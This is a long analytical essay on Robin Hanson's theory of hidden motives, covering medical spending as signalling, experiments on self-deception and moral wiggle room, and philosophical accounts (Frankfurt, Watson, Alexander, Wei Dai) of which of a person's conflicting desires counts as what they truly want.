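
People say they buy medicine to get well. *Cut Medicine in Half* (Hanson, 2007) argued that much of what they buy does little for their health. Its main evidence was an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. From 1974 to 1982, RAND randomly assigned more than two thousand families in six cities to pay anything from nothing to the full price for medical care. Families with free care used about 30 per cent more of it, but showed no significant benefit on five general measures of health. People with free glasses saw better. People with free care also had lower blood pressure, at a significance level of 3 per cent, but the researchers checked about thirty measures, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

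*it is about signaling! :)*, the blogger Artir Kel's review of the book on Nintil, lists other puzzles about what patients pay attention to. Patients rarely seek a second opinion, and they often prefer complicated procedures to cheap and simple remedies. When researchers published hospitals' death rates for surgery, patients hardly changed where they went, although a prominent news story about one patient's death did affect admissions. People demanded leeches and elaborate rituals long before medicine could do much good.

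Hanson argues that medicine is partly a gift. In *Showing that you care* (2007), he tried to explain these puzzles with a few assumptions about human evolution. Our ancestors depended on allies but couldn't be sure who would stand by them, and caring for a sick ally was a way to prove loyalty. For that purpose, how much a person spent mattered more than whether the treatment worked, and signs of quality that everyone could see mattered more than private information. Simler and Hanson call the modern version "conspicuous caring". The theory still allows for sincere concern, since it assumes that people "honestly cared about those who remained allies" (abstract in Overcoming Bias' *Showing That You Care*).

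If medical spending is conspicuous caring, people should spend more on medicine when their neighbours do, to avoid looking less devoted. Simler and Hanson cite a study as evidence that people with similar incomes spend more on health care in richer countries. Kel replies that the study compared national totals and didn't follow anyone who moved from a poor country to a rich one. He adds that economists disagree about the pattern even at the national level.

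He also lists rival explanations: the public knows little about medicine, where it is especially hard to find out what works; insurance hides the cost; doctors lobby for their own interests; voters want the poor to have care; and frightened people prefer to avoid risks. The health economists who answered Hanson in 2007 offered similar explanations. Alan Garber pointed out that the antibiotic ampicillin saves lives in meningitis but works no better than a placebo against a cold. A patient who demands it for a cold may simply be generalising from the wrong case. Garber also noted that many cancer doctors had made most of their money by dispensing chemotherapy, because the margins on the drugs were large.

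Hanson thinks such lists are too easy to write. In *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain*, his reply to Kel on Overcoming Bias, he argues that ignorance alone would lead people to buy too little medicine as often as too much. Anyone who blames ignorance must add an assumption about the direction of the mistake, and another about why so many societies make it. Each added assumption makes the whole explanation less likely to be true. For example, three independent assumptions that each have a 0.7 chance of being right have a 0.34 chance of all being right.

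This is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't favour Hanson as clearly as he suggests. We already have good reason to believe that insurance hides costs and that doctors respond to fees, and assumptions like these barely weaken a theory, which was roughly Kel's answer. Hanson's own theory also needs several assumptions about prehistoric life that are much harder to check. His better argument is that a general bias can't explain why people buy too much medicine in particular, since they can't buy too much of everything.

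In Astral Codex Ten's *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander argued that the insurance experiments were too weak to detect health benefits that probably existed. In Oregon, for instance, a 2008 lottery gave some poor people public insurance. They took more diabetes drugs, but the researchers couldn't show that they had less diabetes. Alexander calculated that the experiment would have missed the benefit even if the drugs worked as well as other research suggests. The two also argued over an experiment in the Indian state of Karnataka, where researchers found that free insurance raised hospital use only when they counted spillovers. Hanson didn't think that mattered, and in Overcoming Bias' *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine* he stressed that hospital use had risen a great deal among 52,000 people without any overall effect on health.

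Hanson and Alexander ended up closer to agreement than they began. In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson said his claim was only about extra medicine. Going from $5,000 of care a year to $7,000 might add little health on average, even though vaccines and emergency care plainly save lives. Alexander called this a reasonable position, not far from his own, and apologised for having doubted that Hanson held it, but he still disagreed about the experiments.

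Even if Hanson is right that extra medicine is wasteful, that doesn't show why people use it. The RAND result fits his theory rather awkwardly. Families used more medical care when it was free, but using free care could hardly set them apart from people who cared less. Hanson could answer that a trip to the doctor still takes time and trouble, or that the habit evolved long before insurance. Both answers are plausible, but each adds the kind of assumption he criticises in others.

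The bet that Hanson offered would not settle the matter either. Kel predicted that medical spending would fall as a share of national income once people learned which treatments work. Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that the share would rise over the next ten years in the richest quarter of countries. But it could rise because doctors keep inventing useful treatments. According to David Cutler, another of the economists who answered Hanson, new treatments are the main reason costs have grown. He used to ask people whether they would accept 1975-standard medicine plus $5,000 a year, roughly the increase in spending per person since then, and hardly anyone would.

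A better test follows from Hanson's 2018 interview. He thinks people push ineffective medicine on one another because neither patients nor onlookers know what works, and that they would take more care if onlookers knew more. Researchers could tell two groups of buyers which treatments work, and also tell the friends and relatives of one group. If ignorance is the whole problem, telling the buyers should be enough. If people buy treatment to gain esteem, they should change their behaviour more when their friends and relatives know too. Publishing hospital death rates comes close to such a test, but patients may have ignored the rates because few people read statistical tables.

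The theory is most believable when one person chooses care for another, such as when relatives insist on treatment that a dying patient doesn't want. It is less convincing about someone who goes alone to have a lump examined. The signal could also come from the patient instead of the family. In *Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support*, de Barra, Cownden and Jansson point out that people can fake illness to get others to look after them. In their model, a patient who puts up with a nasty treatment proves that she really needs help. That would explain the leeches at least as well as conspicuous caring does.

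### Fooling oneself to fool others

Simler and Hanson also need to explain why people would hide such motives from themselves. They rely on the idea that self-deception helps people deceive others, which the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s and developed with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). Liars can give themselves away through nervousness, trying too hard to control their behaviour, or the effort of keeping a false story straight. A person who believes her own story has none of these problems. If others find out that it is false, they are also likely to punish her less because she made an honest mistake.

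Kel objects that real self-deception should mean believing one thing while knowing the opposite at some hidden level. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that biased searching or remembering is enough, even if the mind keeps no accurate record of the truth. On their account, the environmentalist who never looks up what her SUV emits can deceive herself without knowing the figure at any level.

Researchers have tested this theory more directly since 2009, when one of Alexander's readers reasonably complained that it had very little evidence behind it. In *Self-Deception Facilitates Interpersonal Persuasion* (2017), Megan Smith, Trivers and von Hippel paid people to write persuasively about a man they had watched on video. Those who had to make him sound likeable or unlikeable gathered information in a biased way and came to believe more of their own case. Readers also found the writers with biased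 information more convincing.

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele ran two experiments with 688 people in total. Participants took a difficult test, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. The researchers privately asked all participants how well they thought they had done, and those who knew about the money were more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also gave participants feedback that was partly random. Participants who became more confident because of lucky feedback were more persuasive afterwards.

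These results support two of the theory's claims: the prospect of persuading someone makes people more confident, and confidence helps them persuade. But the studies tested beliefs about a stranger on video or a test score, formed in a single session. They give much weaker support to the idea that someone could be mistaken for thirty years about why she loves her work.

### Near and far

Believing one's own professed ideals can be expensive, since a person who sincerely thinks she cares about people in the distant future might start saving money for them. In Overcoming Bias' *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, Hanson explains how people avoid this. People think in detail about things that are close to them in time, space or social life, and about events that are real and likely. They think about distant or hypothetical things only in outline. Opinions about distant matters rarely have consequences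 for the person who holds them, but other people judge her by them.

Hanson therefore suggests that people manage their image mostly through abstract, "far" thinking and make decisions mostly through detailed, "near" thinking. Dividing opinions by distance takes less effort than maintaining two complete sets and remembering which to use, and it gives roughly the same result. Hanson thinks this explains why people oppose immigration but value the foreigners they work with, and why they say they want to lose weight but don't eat less. He says that perhaps neither way of thinking is the "true" one.

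One of his readers pointed out that dieting is a poor example, because dieters know that their long-term and short-term wishes conflict and often talk about it. The same conflict can arise without an audience. A castaway with one tin of biscuits could resolve to make them last a month and finish them within days. In that case, the near-far pattern shows only that nearby things are tempting. If ideals exist mainly for show, the gap between plans and conduct should be wider for plans that people announce than for plans they keep to themselves.

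Hanson found some further support in psychology experiments. According to research he quotes in *Far is Hypocritical*, on Overcoming Bias, moral principles guide people's judgements about distant situations more than their judgements about near ones. In other studies, people made to feel powerful thought more abstractly. They also condemned cheating by others more strictly, but reported better results for themselves in a dice game they played alone for lottery tickets. Hanson suspects that abstract thinking links power to hypocrisy, but the studies he quotes don't test this. Many experiments that briefly put people into a state of mind have also failed when other researchers repeated them with larger samples.

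Hanson offers a more personal example in Overcoming Bias' *What Hypocrisy Feels Like*. People like the idea of utopia but dislike almost every utopia that someone describes in detail. Hanson's explanation is that they secretly want to defeat their rivals, and a perfect society would give them no excuse to fight. A more mundane explanation is that everyone can agree on peace and prosperity but people have different tastes in the details, such as whether to eat breakfast communally.

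### What a habit is for

Hanson's explanations of why people buy medicine or praise utopia mostly describe what a habit achieves, which isn't necessarily what the person is trying to achieve. An ultimate explanation concerns why a behaviour exists, and a proximate one concerns how it works. *Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences* warns that some evolutionary writing about human behaviour conflates the two.

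Kel makes the same complaint about Simler and Hanson, and Hanson largely accepts the description. "We are focused on distal, not proximate, causes," he replies. By distal causes he means the evolutionary or cultural pressures that shaped a habit. He and Simler use "motives" for the purposes a habit serves and "self-deception" for people's suspicious failure to notice those purposes. He adds that their usage may differ from some technical definitions, and that they haven't proved the hidden motives are central.

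The philosopher Agnes Callard challenged Hanson on this in *Hidden Motives*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Sexual desire presumably evolved because it led to children, but many people want sex and don't want children. Callard said learning about the evolutionary origin of her desires "teaches me nothing" about them. Hanson replied that this origin explains many details of sexual desire, such as why men are especially attracted to signs of fertility. He also thinks people can adjust their feelings a little once they know what those feelings are for. For example, when he is ill, he tells himself not to worry about whether he sees a doctor today or tomorrow.

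Contraception is a simple reason to side with Callard. If a couple's hidden motive for sex were to have children, they would have no reason to use contraceptives. A hidden motive, unlike an evolutionary function, should still affect what a person does when circumstances change. For example, a donor who secretly wants applause should give less when nobody can find out. If she gives just as much, applause may help explain why generosity evolved, but it doesn't explain why she donated.

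A practice can also work as a signal without anyone hiding their motives, even from themselves. Kel agrees with Simler and Hanson that a degree largely certifies that a student was already clever and hard-working. Employers pay much more for the final year of university than for the earlier ones, which makes little sense if they are paying for what students learn. But students readily admit they are there to get a job. They may be wrong about how useful the lectures are, and governments may require useless subjects because officials sincerely believe in them.

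A theory of hidden motives can also become too flexible. In the 2018 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hanson how introverts could be signalling when they avoid attention. Hanson suggested that they are showing people that they have little to hide. He has since observed that few people have looked for hidden motives in new areas of life, and suggested that hidden motives might explain that too. He may be right both times, but if the theory can explain outgoing people as well as shy ones, and interest in hidden motives as well as indifference to them, then none of these observations is evidence for it.

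### What an excuse is worth

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave the theory a more testable form in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) and later papers. In their models, people care about money and the good they do, but they also want to seem generous. They may want to seem generous to others, such as neighbours, or to themselves, which is called self-signalling.

In a simple version of this idea, a person chooses the selfish act when she gains more from it than she loses in image. Suppose keeping some money is worth 4 to her. Her neighbour's esteem is worth 8 to her if she shares the money, but only 2 if she keeps it and he can see exactly what she did. She would then gain 4 by keeping the money but lose 6 in image, so she shares it.

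Now suppose she has a possible excuse, such as not having known that anyone else needed the money. The neighbour thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the excuse is true. If it is, he thinks as well of her as if she had shared. On average his esteem is now worth

⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 2 = 6,

which is only 2 less than if she had shared. Since 4 is greater than 2, she keeps the money. Deniability has reversed her choice, even though she values money, generosity and esteem exactly as much as before.

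Even a weak excuse can be enough. Her image loss is 6(1 − *q*) if the neighbour believes the excuse with probability *q*, so she keeps the money whenever 4 > 6(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/3. Hanson describes an even weaker excuse, a man who drinks in the street from a bottle in a paper bag. The police know what is in the bag, but they can claim they didn't.

These numbers leave out that, in Bénabou and Tirole's models, the image loss depends on what other people do. If everyone keeps the money, observers learn little about a person from seeing them keep it. But even the simple version makes a testable prediction, that people should behave more selfishly when they have an excuse, even if the excuse doesn't change who gets what. People who cared only about money, or only about fair outcomes, would act the same with or without an excuse.

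### The coin and the unopened envelope

The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested a similar idea in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). They asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant they would never meet. One task offered raffle tickets for a prize, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The other participant would believe that chance had decided who got which task. In the first study, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task, though hardly any of them said afterwards that this was the most moral choice.

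In the next study the researchers provided a coin and mentioned that most people considered a coin flip the fairest method. In private, ten of the 20 students flipped the coin, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine students out of ten only about once in 93 tries, so some of them almost certainly ignored the result, reinterpreted it or flipped again. Even so, the students who had flipped the coin thought they had acted more morally than those who hadn't.

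Perhaps some of the students who flipped the coin hadn't decided beforehand which side meant what. Batson and colleagues (1999) checked this in *Moral Hypocrisy* by labelling the sides of the coin, and most students who flipped it still took the better task. In another study, some students made the decision in front of a mirror, which psychologists use to make people more aware of their own standards. Exactly half of those who flipped the coin there took the better task, as we would expect if they obeyed it.

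The samples were very small, and nobody can say which students cheated. About five of the original ten would have won honestly, so perhaps only four fudged the result. People look more honest in a much larger body of research. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which participants could earn more by misreporting something only they had seen, such as the roll of a die. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

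Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) offered people a different excuse in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. In the basic version of their experiment, each person chose between option A, which gave her $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which gave them $5 each. Of 19 people, 14 (74 per cent) chose B.

In another version, people could see that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but they couldn't see what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make A better for both of them. People could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. Out of 32 people, 14 didn't click. Of the 16 people who faced the original payments, only 6 (about 38 per cent) chose the fair option.

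People who simply wanted a fair result would have clicked, and those who simply wanted the extra dollar would have taken it in the first version too. Many people seem to have been willing to give up a dollar to avoid being openly unfair, but unwilling to find out whether they were being unfair.

Other researchers have repeated this experiment many times and still found the effect, though a smaller one. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined data from 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. The share who acted altruistically was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when the researchers gave it to them.

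However, some people may stay ignorant because they skip an optional step, not because they want an excuse. Zachary Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, changed what participants had to do to remain ignorant. When they had to click to learn the stranger's payment, 45 per cent stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25 per cent chose ignorance, and when they had to click to avoid the information, only 3 per cent did. The large effect of the default could mean that many people were merely passive, but it could also mean that ignorance is a worse excuse when a person has to ask for it.

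Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tried to separate these explanations in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023). They compared the usual experiment with versions that removed any threat to a person's image but kept the other features the same. Among 6,421 people, they found that image concerns do lead people to avoid information, but much less than earlier researchers had assumed. Much of the avoidance that had looked like excuse-making also occurred in the versions with no threat to image.

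### Caring about fairness, or about feeling fair

The experiments give good evidence that some people act more selfishly when they have an excuse, and that they look for excuses without being asked. This counts against the view that people share money with a stranger only because they want the stranger to have it. But it doesn't show that people only pretend to care about fairness. Most people in Vu and her colleagues' data chose to find out how their decision would affect others, even when they could remain ignorant. They were about seven percentage points more likely to act altruistically than people who were given the information automatically, which is what we would expect if less generous people tended to stay ignorant.

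Batson's students seem to have cared more about fairness than his phrase "moral hypocrisy" suggests. The other participant would believe that chance had decided whether or not the student flipped the coin, so a student who wanted only the raffle tickets could have taken the better task without flipping it. The students who flipped the coin and then fudged the result went to some trouble to feel that they had been fair, which would have been pointless if fairness meant nothing to them.

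However, a person can want to feel fair without wanting to be fair. Imagine a drug that would convince a person that she had treated everyone justly, whatever she had done. If she cared only about her self-image, she would take it before every selfish act. If she cared about how other people fared, she would refuse it, because her selfish acts would still leave them worse off. Leaving the stranger's payment hidden has a similar but weaker effect, and about two people in five do so, though not all of them to protect their self-image. Someone who looks at the payment and then gives up the dollar is acting like the person who refuses the drug.

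The same distinction can help explain the environmentalist's behaviour. Her friends could offer to show her, privately and for free, how much her SUV pollutes. If she would rather not know, but drives less once she can't avoid knowing, she was staying ignorant to avoid discomfort, and she cared enough about the environment for the facts to bother her. If she looks at the figures and drives as much as before, she may care less than she says, or she may think that one car makes no difference.

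The drinker's case is further from what these researchers studied. They watched people divide small sums or small favours with strangers, usually once, and nobody in their experiments had a craving. Caplan thinks heavy drinkers find "I have a disease" a convenient excuse. If so, and if the excuse affects how much they drink, they should drink less among people who don't accept it. That prediction is testable, but not by having people divide $10 with a stranger.

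## Which part of a divided mind speaks for the person?

Suppose researchers tested that prediction and found that heavy drinkers drink less among people who reject the excuse. They would know more about what influences a drinker's behavior, but he would still crave whiskey and wish he didn't. Anyone who wanted to take his side would need a reason to treat one of these desires as what he truly wants.

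### Two addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered such a reason in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). People usually have many desires at once, and Frankfurt uses "will" for the one that moves a person to act. People can also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and he may even make sure he can't get any.

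Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to determine what they do. A man may want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, for example. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He thinks having such volitions is what makes someone a person, and he calls a creature without them a "wanton". All animals and very young children are wantons in this sense, and adults sometimes act like them.

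He then compares two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their craving. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The other, a wanton, may be clever about getting the drug and may feel some aversion to it as well as a craving, but he doesn't care which feeling wins. An observer could not tell the two men apart by how often they take the drug.

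Frankfurt grants that both of the unwilling addict's desires are literally his own. But by wanting the desire to abstain to determine what he does, the addict identifies with it and makes it "more truly his own". That is why he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will, although nobody else is forcing him. By the same reasoning, a drinker who wants his wish for sobriety to determine what he does identifies with that wish, even if he never stays sober for a week.

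Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. He adds that people can be as conflicted and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about their ordinary ones. A person's second-order volition may therefore differ from his reflective preference. A defender of the Cynic's Theory could also accept all of Frankfurt's account and reply that the drinker is wrong about which desire he wants to win.

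### One more contender

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a desire should have any special authority because it is about another desire. The drinker wants whiskey, wants to be sober, and wants his desire to be sober to win. He may also wish that he could drink without minding so much, which is a second-order desire that conflicts with the first. Second-order desires therefore add to the conflict without settling it. The drinker might not even care which of them wins, in which case he is a wanton about his second-order desires.

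Frankfurt saw that the levels of desire could go on forever, but he argued that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively. If a man wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work and someone asks whether he wants to want that, he can properly reply that the question doesn't arise. Watson thought that this either failed as an answer or made the higher levels unnecessary, because if commitment makes a desire the man's own, he can commit himself directly to doing his work. Direct commitment is also closer to how people make decisions, since they usually ask what is most worth doing and only rarely which of their desires they want to act on.

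Watson's own account starts from a distinction he finds in Plato between wanting something and thinking it good. For example, a mother might have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, or a squash player who is losing badly might want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. They see no value in these acts, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people see some value in what they want, but want it more strongly than they value it.

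For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that he would put forward, when calm and not deceiving himself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He uses them, together with his beliefs about the facts, to judge what he should do all things considered, though something else may actually motivate him. Watson thinks his values represent him because they are the standpoint from which he judges everything, including his own desires. He can reject some of his values only by relying on others, so if he gave up all of them at once, he would have no standpoint from which to reject anything.

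This does not automatically favour the sober side of a conflict. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules fed them and they no longer had an appetite. Watson mentions a report that H. G. Wells regarded a world society and sex as the most important themes of his life. If the drinker would calmly describe his evenings drinking whiskey as among the best things in his life, then whiskey is one of his values.

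Watson's view doesn't automatically favour professed ideals either. Someone's upbringing may leave her with an aversion to divorce that she expresses in moral language and feels guilty about resisting, even though she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson treats this aversion much as he treats a craving, because it persists without her agreement. The environmentalist's guilt about her unsorted rubbish could be of this kind. Watson also accepts, as economists should be pleased to hear, that if a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that she didn't hold it.

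Watson's account explains more convincingly than Frankfurt's why the mother's urge does not speak for her. It is harder to apply to the drinker, because desires can affect judgements. At eleven at night he may sincerely think that the whiskey is worth it, though he thought otherwise at noon and will again at breakfast. Watson suspects that judgements like the one at eleven often involve self-deception, and admits that they make it difficult to identify a person's values. His definition relies on what a person thinks in a calm moment, so an observer has to decide which of the drinker's moments are calm. Someone may also hold conflicting values and have no settled view about which matters more.

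Another difficulty is where the values came from. In the introduction to his 1982 collection, Watson wrote that Frankfurt's theory accounts for compulsion but not for brainwashing. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love the lives it gives them, might well have effective second-order volitions. Watson added in a footnote that the same objection applies to his own essay. A conditioned citizen could calmly and sincerely describe the good life as the state had taught him to.

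### Taking the conscious mind's word for it

Alexander divided the mind more crudely, into conscious and unconscious parts, and sided with the conscious part at the end of *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* He argued that conscious minds can reason, consider morality and have experiences, while unconscious minds can't. Hanson asked in the comments whether that was the whole argument. Alexander replied that he had thought it was obvious, then set out a longer case.

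Alexander defined his conscious self as the part that produces his stream of verbal thought and settles what he would do if he had unlimited willpower. He defined his unconscious as whatever prevents him from doing it. For example, he can reason that ghosts almost certainly don't exist and still run from a haunted house, or that the worst a woman can do if he asks her out is say no and still not ask. He also has an instinct to value a photogenic American's life above a starving Ethiopian's, which he wouldn't respect in anybody else, and his OCD can make him feel that he must close a door eighty-two times. He saw no reason to give faulty circuits in his brain the respect he gives to a whole human being.

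Hanson objected that the conscious mind was judging its own case. Alexander's evidence that it was the more rational and moral part consisted of its own opinions, which could easily be biased and self-serving. "Any idea what opinions your unconscious mind has on these matters?" Hanson asked. He wanted people to look for a peaceful compromise between the parts of themselves, though he didn't claim that the unconscious was right. He complained that several people he had recently argued with preferred "vigilant internal war".

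Alexander answered that one could dismiss any argument this way. His belief that creationists are wrong about evolution is also an opinion of his conscious mind. If that were enough to discredit it, we would have to throw out everyone's reasons on every subject, including the shape of the Earth. He also doubted that his unconscious had any opinions. He thought of it as a collection of drives and processes that disagreed with him no more than his kidneys did. He said that if he had multiple personalities, he would treat the others with respect.

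Hanson then made the narrower point that a list of the unconscious mind's mistakes doesn't show that conscious thought makes fewer. Showing that one system is more reliable than another requires evidence that compares them.

Alexander is right that nobody can give a reason without using the part of the mind that gives reasons. But his comparison with creationism works because biologists can check their beliefs about evolution against fossils. He could settle some of his internal conflicts in a similar way, by counting how often an old house has turned out to contain a ghost, or how often a rejection has done him lasting harm, and comparing that with what his fear led him to expect. This is the comparative evidence that Hanson wanted, and it would probably favour Alexander. No such record could show that the Ethiopian's life matters as much as the American's, or that studying is worth more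 than an evening on Reddit. On these questions, we can favour conscious judgments only by using standards that themselves come from conscious thought.

Alexander's conclusion also depended partly on his definitions. If the "conscious self" includes whatever he would do with unlimited willpower, then choosing it as the real self comes close to assuming the answer. Hanson made a similar complaint about a footnote in which Alexander had linked conscious goals to the person and unconscious ones to his genes.

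Hanson's idea of a compromise was no clearer. Alexander asked whether Hanson meant that people owe something to their unconscious, as they might to a friend, or only that they would benefit from some inner peace. Another reader proposed a practical version, arguing that behaviour a person regrets usually gets her something she wants or once wanted, and that she can't look for a better way to get it until she knows what it is. Alexander didn't object. This approach could help the drinker, who might discover that he drinks to sleep, but it uses his craving only as information and gives it no weight in deciding what he should do.

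Hanson explains his distrust of conscious ideals more fully in *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, on his blog. He compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which tells a high-minded story about whatever the company does. The department has some influence, because it can warn the boss that a decision will look bad, but profits mostly drive the decisions. Hanson says that people who notice their own hypocrisy can either start living up to their ideals or admit that they care about them less than they thought. Most try to live up to them, but in his view they mostly add another layer of self-deception, such as telling themselves that they have read an article that says their favourite charity is one of the good ones. He guesses that a mind forced to be more honest would usually admit to low motives and only sometimes adopt higher ones.

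One of Hanson's readers accepted that he might be wrong about the causes of his actions, but denied that this made his ideals any less his own. He had chosen them, and now he had to enforce that decision. Like Frankfurt, the reader was concerned with which motives he wanted to act on, while Hanson was asking what actually caused his actions. Hanson may well be right about the causes, but his press office analogy doesn't settle which part of the mind to side with. We know whom a press office works for because a company has owners and a legal structure, which a mind lacks. The psychologist Robert Kurzban goes further in *Hypocrisy*, arguing that it is misguided to look for a single self behind both word and deed, because the brain consists of specialised systems that sometimes work against each other. If he is right, neither the part of the mind that explains our actions nor any other part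 is in charge of the whole.

### Would she press the button?

In 2011 Alexander tried another way to tell the two sides apart, one that didn't depend on what a person might say for either side. He imagined being on a diet and feeling an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. If the cookie were instead in a shop, and a red button would teleport it straight into his stomach, he would have no urge to press the button. If a green button would remove his urge to eat cookies, he would press it without hesitation. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't be angry later about missing it.

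By contrast, a boy called Timmy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one. He would avoid a button that removed the ambition, because then he would never go into space. If someone distracted him and he missed the deadline for astronaut school, he would be furious.

Alexander concluded that the boy has a preference and the dieter has only a tendency, which depends on the cookie being there. He thought bargaining with a tendency made as little sense as bargaining with a tornado. He allowed that it might be wise to give in to some urges to prevent worse ones, just as foresters let small fires burn to prevent large ones, but not out of fairness to the urges.

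A reader objected that some unwanted desires make people much more resourceful than the urge for a cookie does. If he wanted heroin, he said, he would invent new ways to get it, not just take it when it was in front of him. So a heroin user would presumably press the red button. Another reader pointed out that the user would also press the green button and consider the problem solved, whereas someone who wanted peace on earth would refuse to have that desire removed. The desire for heroin therefore passes one of Alexander's tests, since the user pursues the drug in new circumstances, but fails the other, since he would rather not have the desire.

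In a third, stranger case, a reader said that he hated his procrastination but avoided trying techniques against it because he feared they might work. He had something like a green button and wouldn't press it. If we judge by what he did, his wish to waste time on the internet passes both tests, although he disowns it. Another reader noted that the same desire can be unwelcome one day and welcome the next. She might resent her wish to read a website the night before a job interview, but enjoy giving in to it after the interview. Alexander conceded in the discussion that his model was too simple.

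The green button is still useful because it turns Frankfurt's question into a question about what a person would do. The secret pill that would remove the drinker's craving is a green button. The environmentalist could ask herself whether she would press two others, one that would make her enjoy sorting her rubbish and one that would stop her caring about the planet. If she would press the first and refuse the second, her laziness resembles the desire for the cookie and her ideal resembles the ambition to go into space. If she would gladly press the second, she doesn't want to care about the planet, even though her membership of several environmental organisations suggested to her friends that she did.

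But the button test has the same limits as Frankfurt's theory. Whether the drinker presses the button may depend on whether he gets the offer at noon or at midnight. A citizen of *Brave New World* would refuse to give up his contentment, and his refusal would only show that the conditioning had worked.

### The mathematician who turns to politics

Conditioning can come from within a person's mind as well as from a government. In December 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a simple imaginary agent whose conscious goals come from another part of its mind. He offered it as a test for anyone who claims to know how to turn people's messy motives into one consistent set of preferences.

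The agent has an unconscious part, which Dai calls the master, and a conscious part, which Dai calls the slave. The unconscious part values health, sex, status and power. It has no direct control over what the agent does, because the conscious part chooses all the actions, but it can reward or punish the conscious part with pleasure and pain, and it can rewrite the conscious part's goals. The conscious part values pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever other goals the unconscious part has given it. It doesn't notice the rewriting, so its interests just seem to change from time to time.

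Dai gives the example of a number theorist. The unconscious part of his mind has made him obsessed with mathematics because it was a promising way for him to gain status. One day he has a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he ought to go into politics and philanthropy. He doesn't realize that the change serves his status and power. Dai later said that he had the philosopher Bertrand Russell in mind, and that he had come to feel more empathy with people who give up their old interests for political causes late in life.

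This model leaves out akrasia, so the drinker could not appear in it. The mathematician always does what he consciously thinks best, and he is sincere, so neither his conduct nor his words would show that anything was wrong. Dai asks whose preferences we should count and considers three answers.

If we treat the mathematician as a whole agent, he really wants health, sex, status and power. Mathematics was only a means to these, and politics is a better one. His goal of doing mathematics is like the goal of a subroutine, which is different from the purpose of the whole program. On this view, someone who wanted to help him would look for whatever career brought him the most prestige, even if that meant dropping both mathematics and philanthropy.

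If we count only the conscious part, the answer depends on when we ask. In the morning the man wants to prove theorems, and after the revelation he wants to help the poor. One argument for counting only the conscious part is that only it has experiences, which is roughly what Alexander thought. Dai added that the conscious part is in charge from day to day and could revolt. It might, for example, build an AI with altruistic goals and switch it on before the unconscious part could remove its altruism. But he thought it seemed wrong for a man's true preferences to depend on the date. One of his readers pointed out that a small boy whose conscious goals were fixed for ever would go through life wanting sweets and video games and thinking girls were icky.

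The remaining option is a compromise between the parts. Dai took this to be Hanson's view and said that he didn't really understand the reason for it. To see what it would involve, suppose that before the revelation the mathematician has three possible careers, with these made-up scores:

| Career | Mathematics | Status and power |
|---|---|---|
| Research that hardly anyone reads | 10 | 2 |
| Popular books about mathematics | 7 | 6 |
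| Politics | 0 | 9 |

If we give the two parts equal weight, the popular books score highest with 6.5, ahead of research with 6 and politics with 4.5. If we give the unconscious part four-fifths of the weight, politics scores highest with 7.2, and the books get 6.2. So a compromise needs a rule for how much each part counts, and nothing in the mathematician's mind provides one.

The revelation makes matters worse because the conscious part then wants politics too, which leaves the two parts nothing to compromise about. The unconscious part has got its way by changing what the conscious part wants. A bargain is hardly fair if one party can change the other's demands whenever it likes.

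Hanson replied to Dai that the conflict came largely from delays and errors in the rewriting, and from the conscious part's inability to see the changes coming. As a compromise, he proposed giving the conscious part goals that needed less adjustment. This would reduce the conflict, but it would do so by bringing the conscious goals closer to what the unconscious part wanted from the start. A mathematician who loved mathematics might not consider that a compromise.

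Several readers doubted that people have such a master. One argued that the real master is evolution, and that an obsession with mathematics is more likely an accident of how people respond to encouragement than a clever plan to win status. Another suggested that people are slaves whose masters are dead, meaning that pleasure and pain still drive them but no one with a coherent purpose is in charge.

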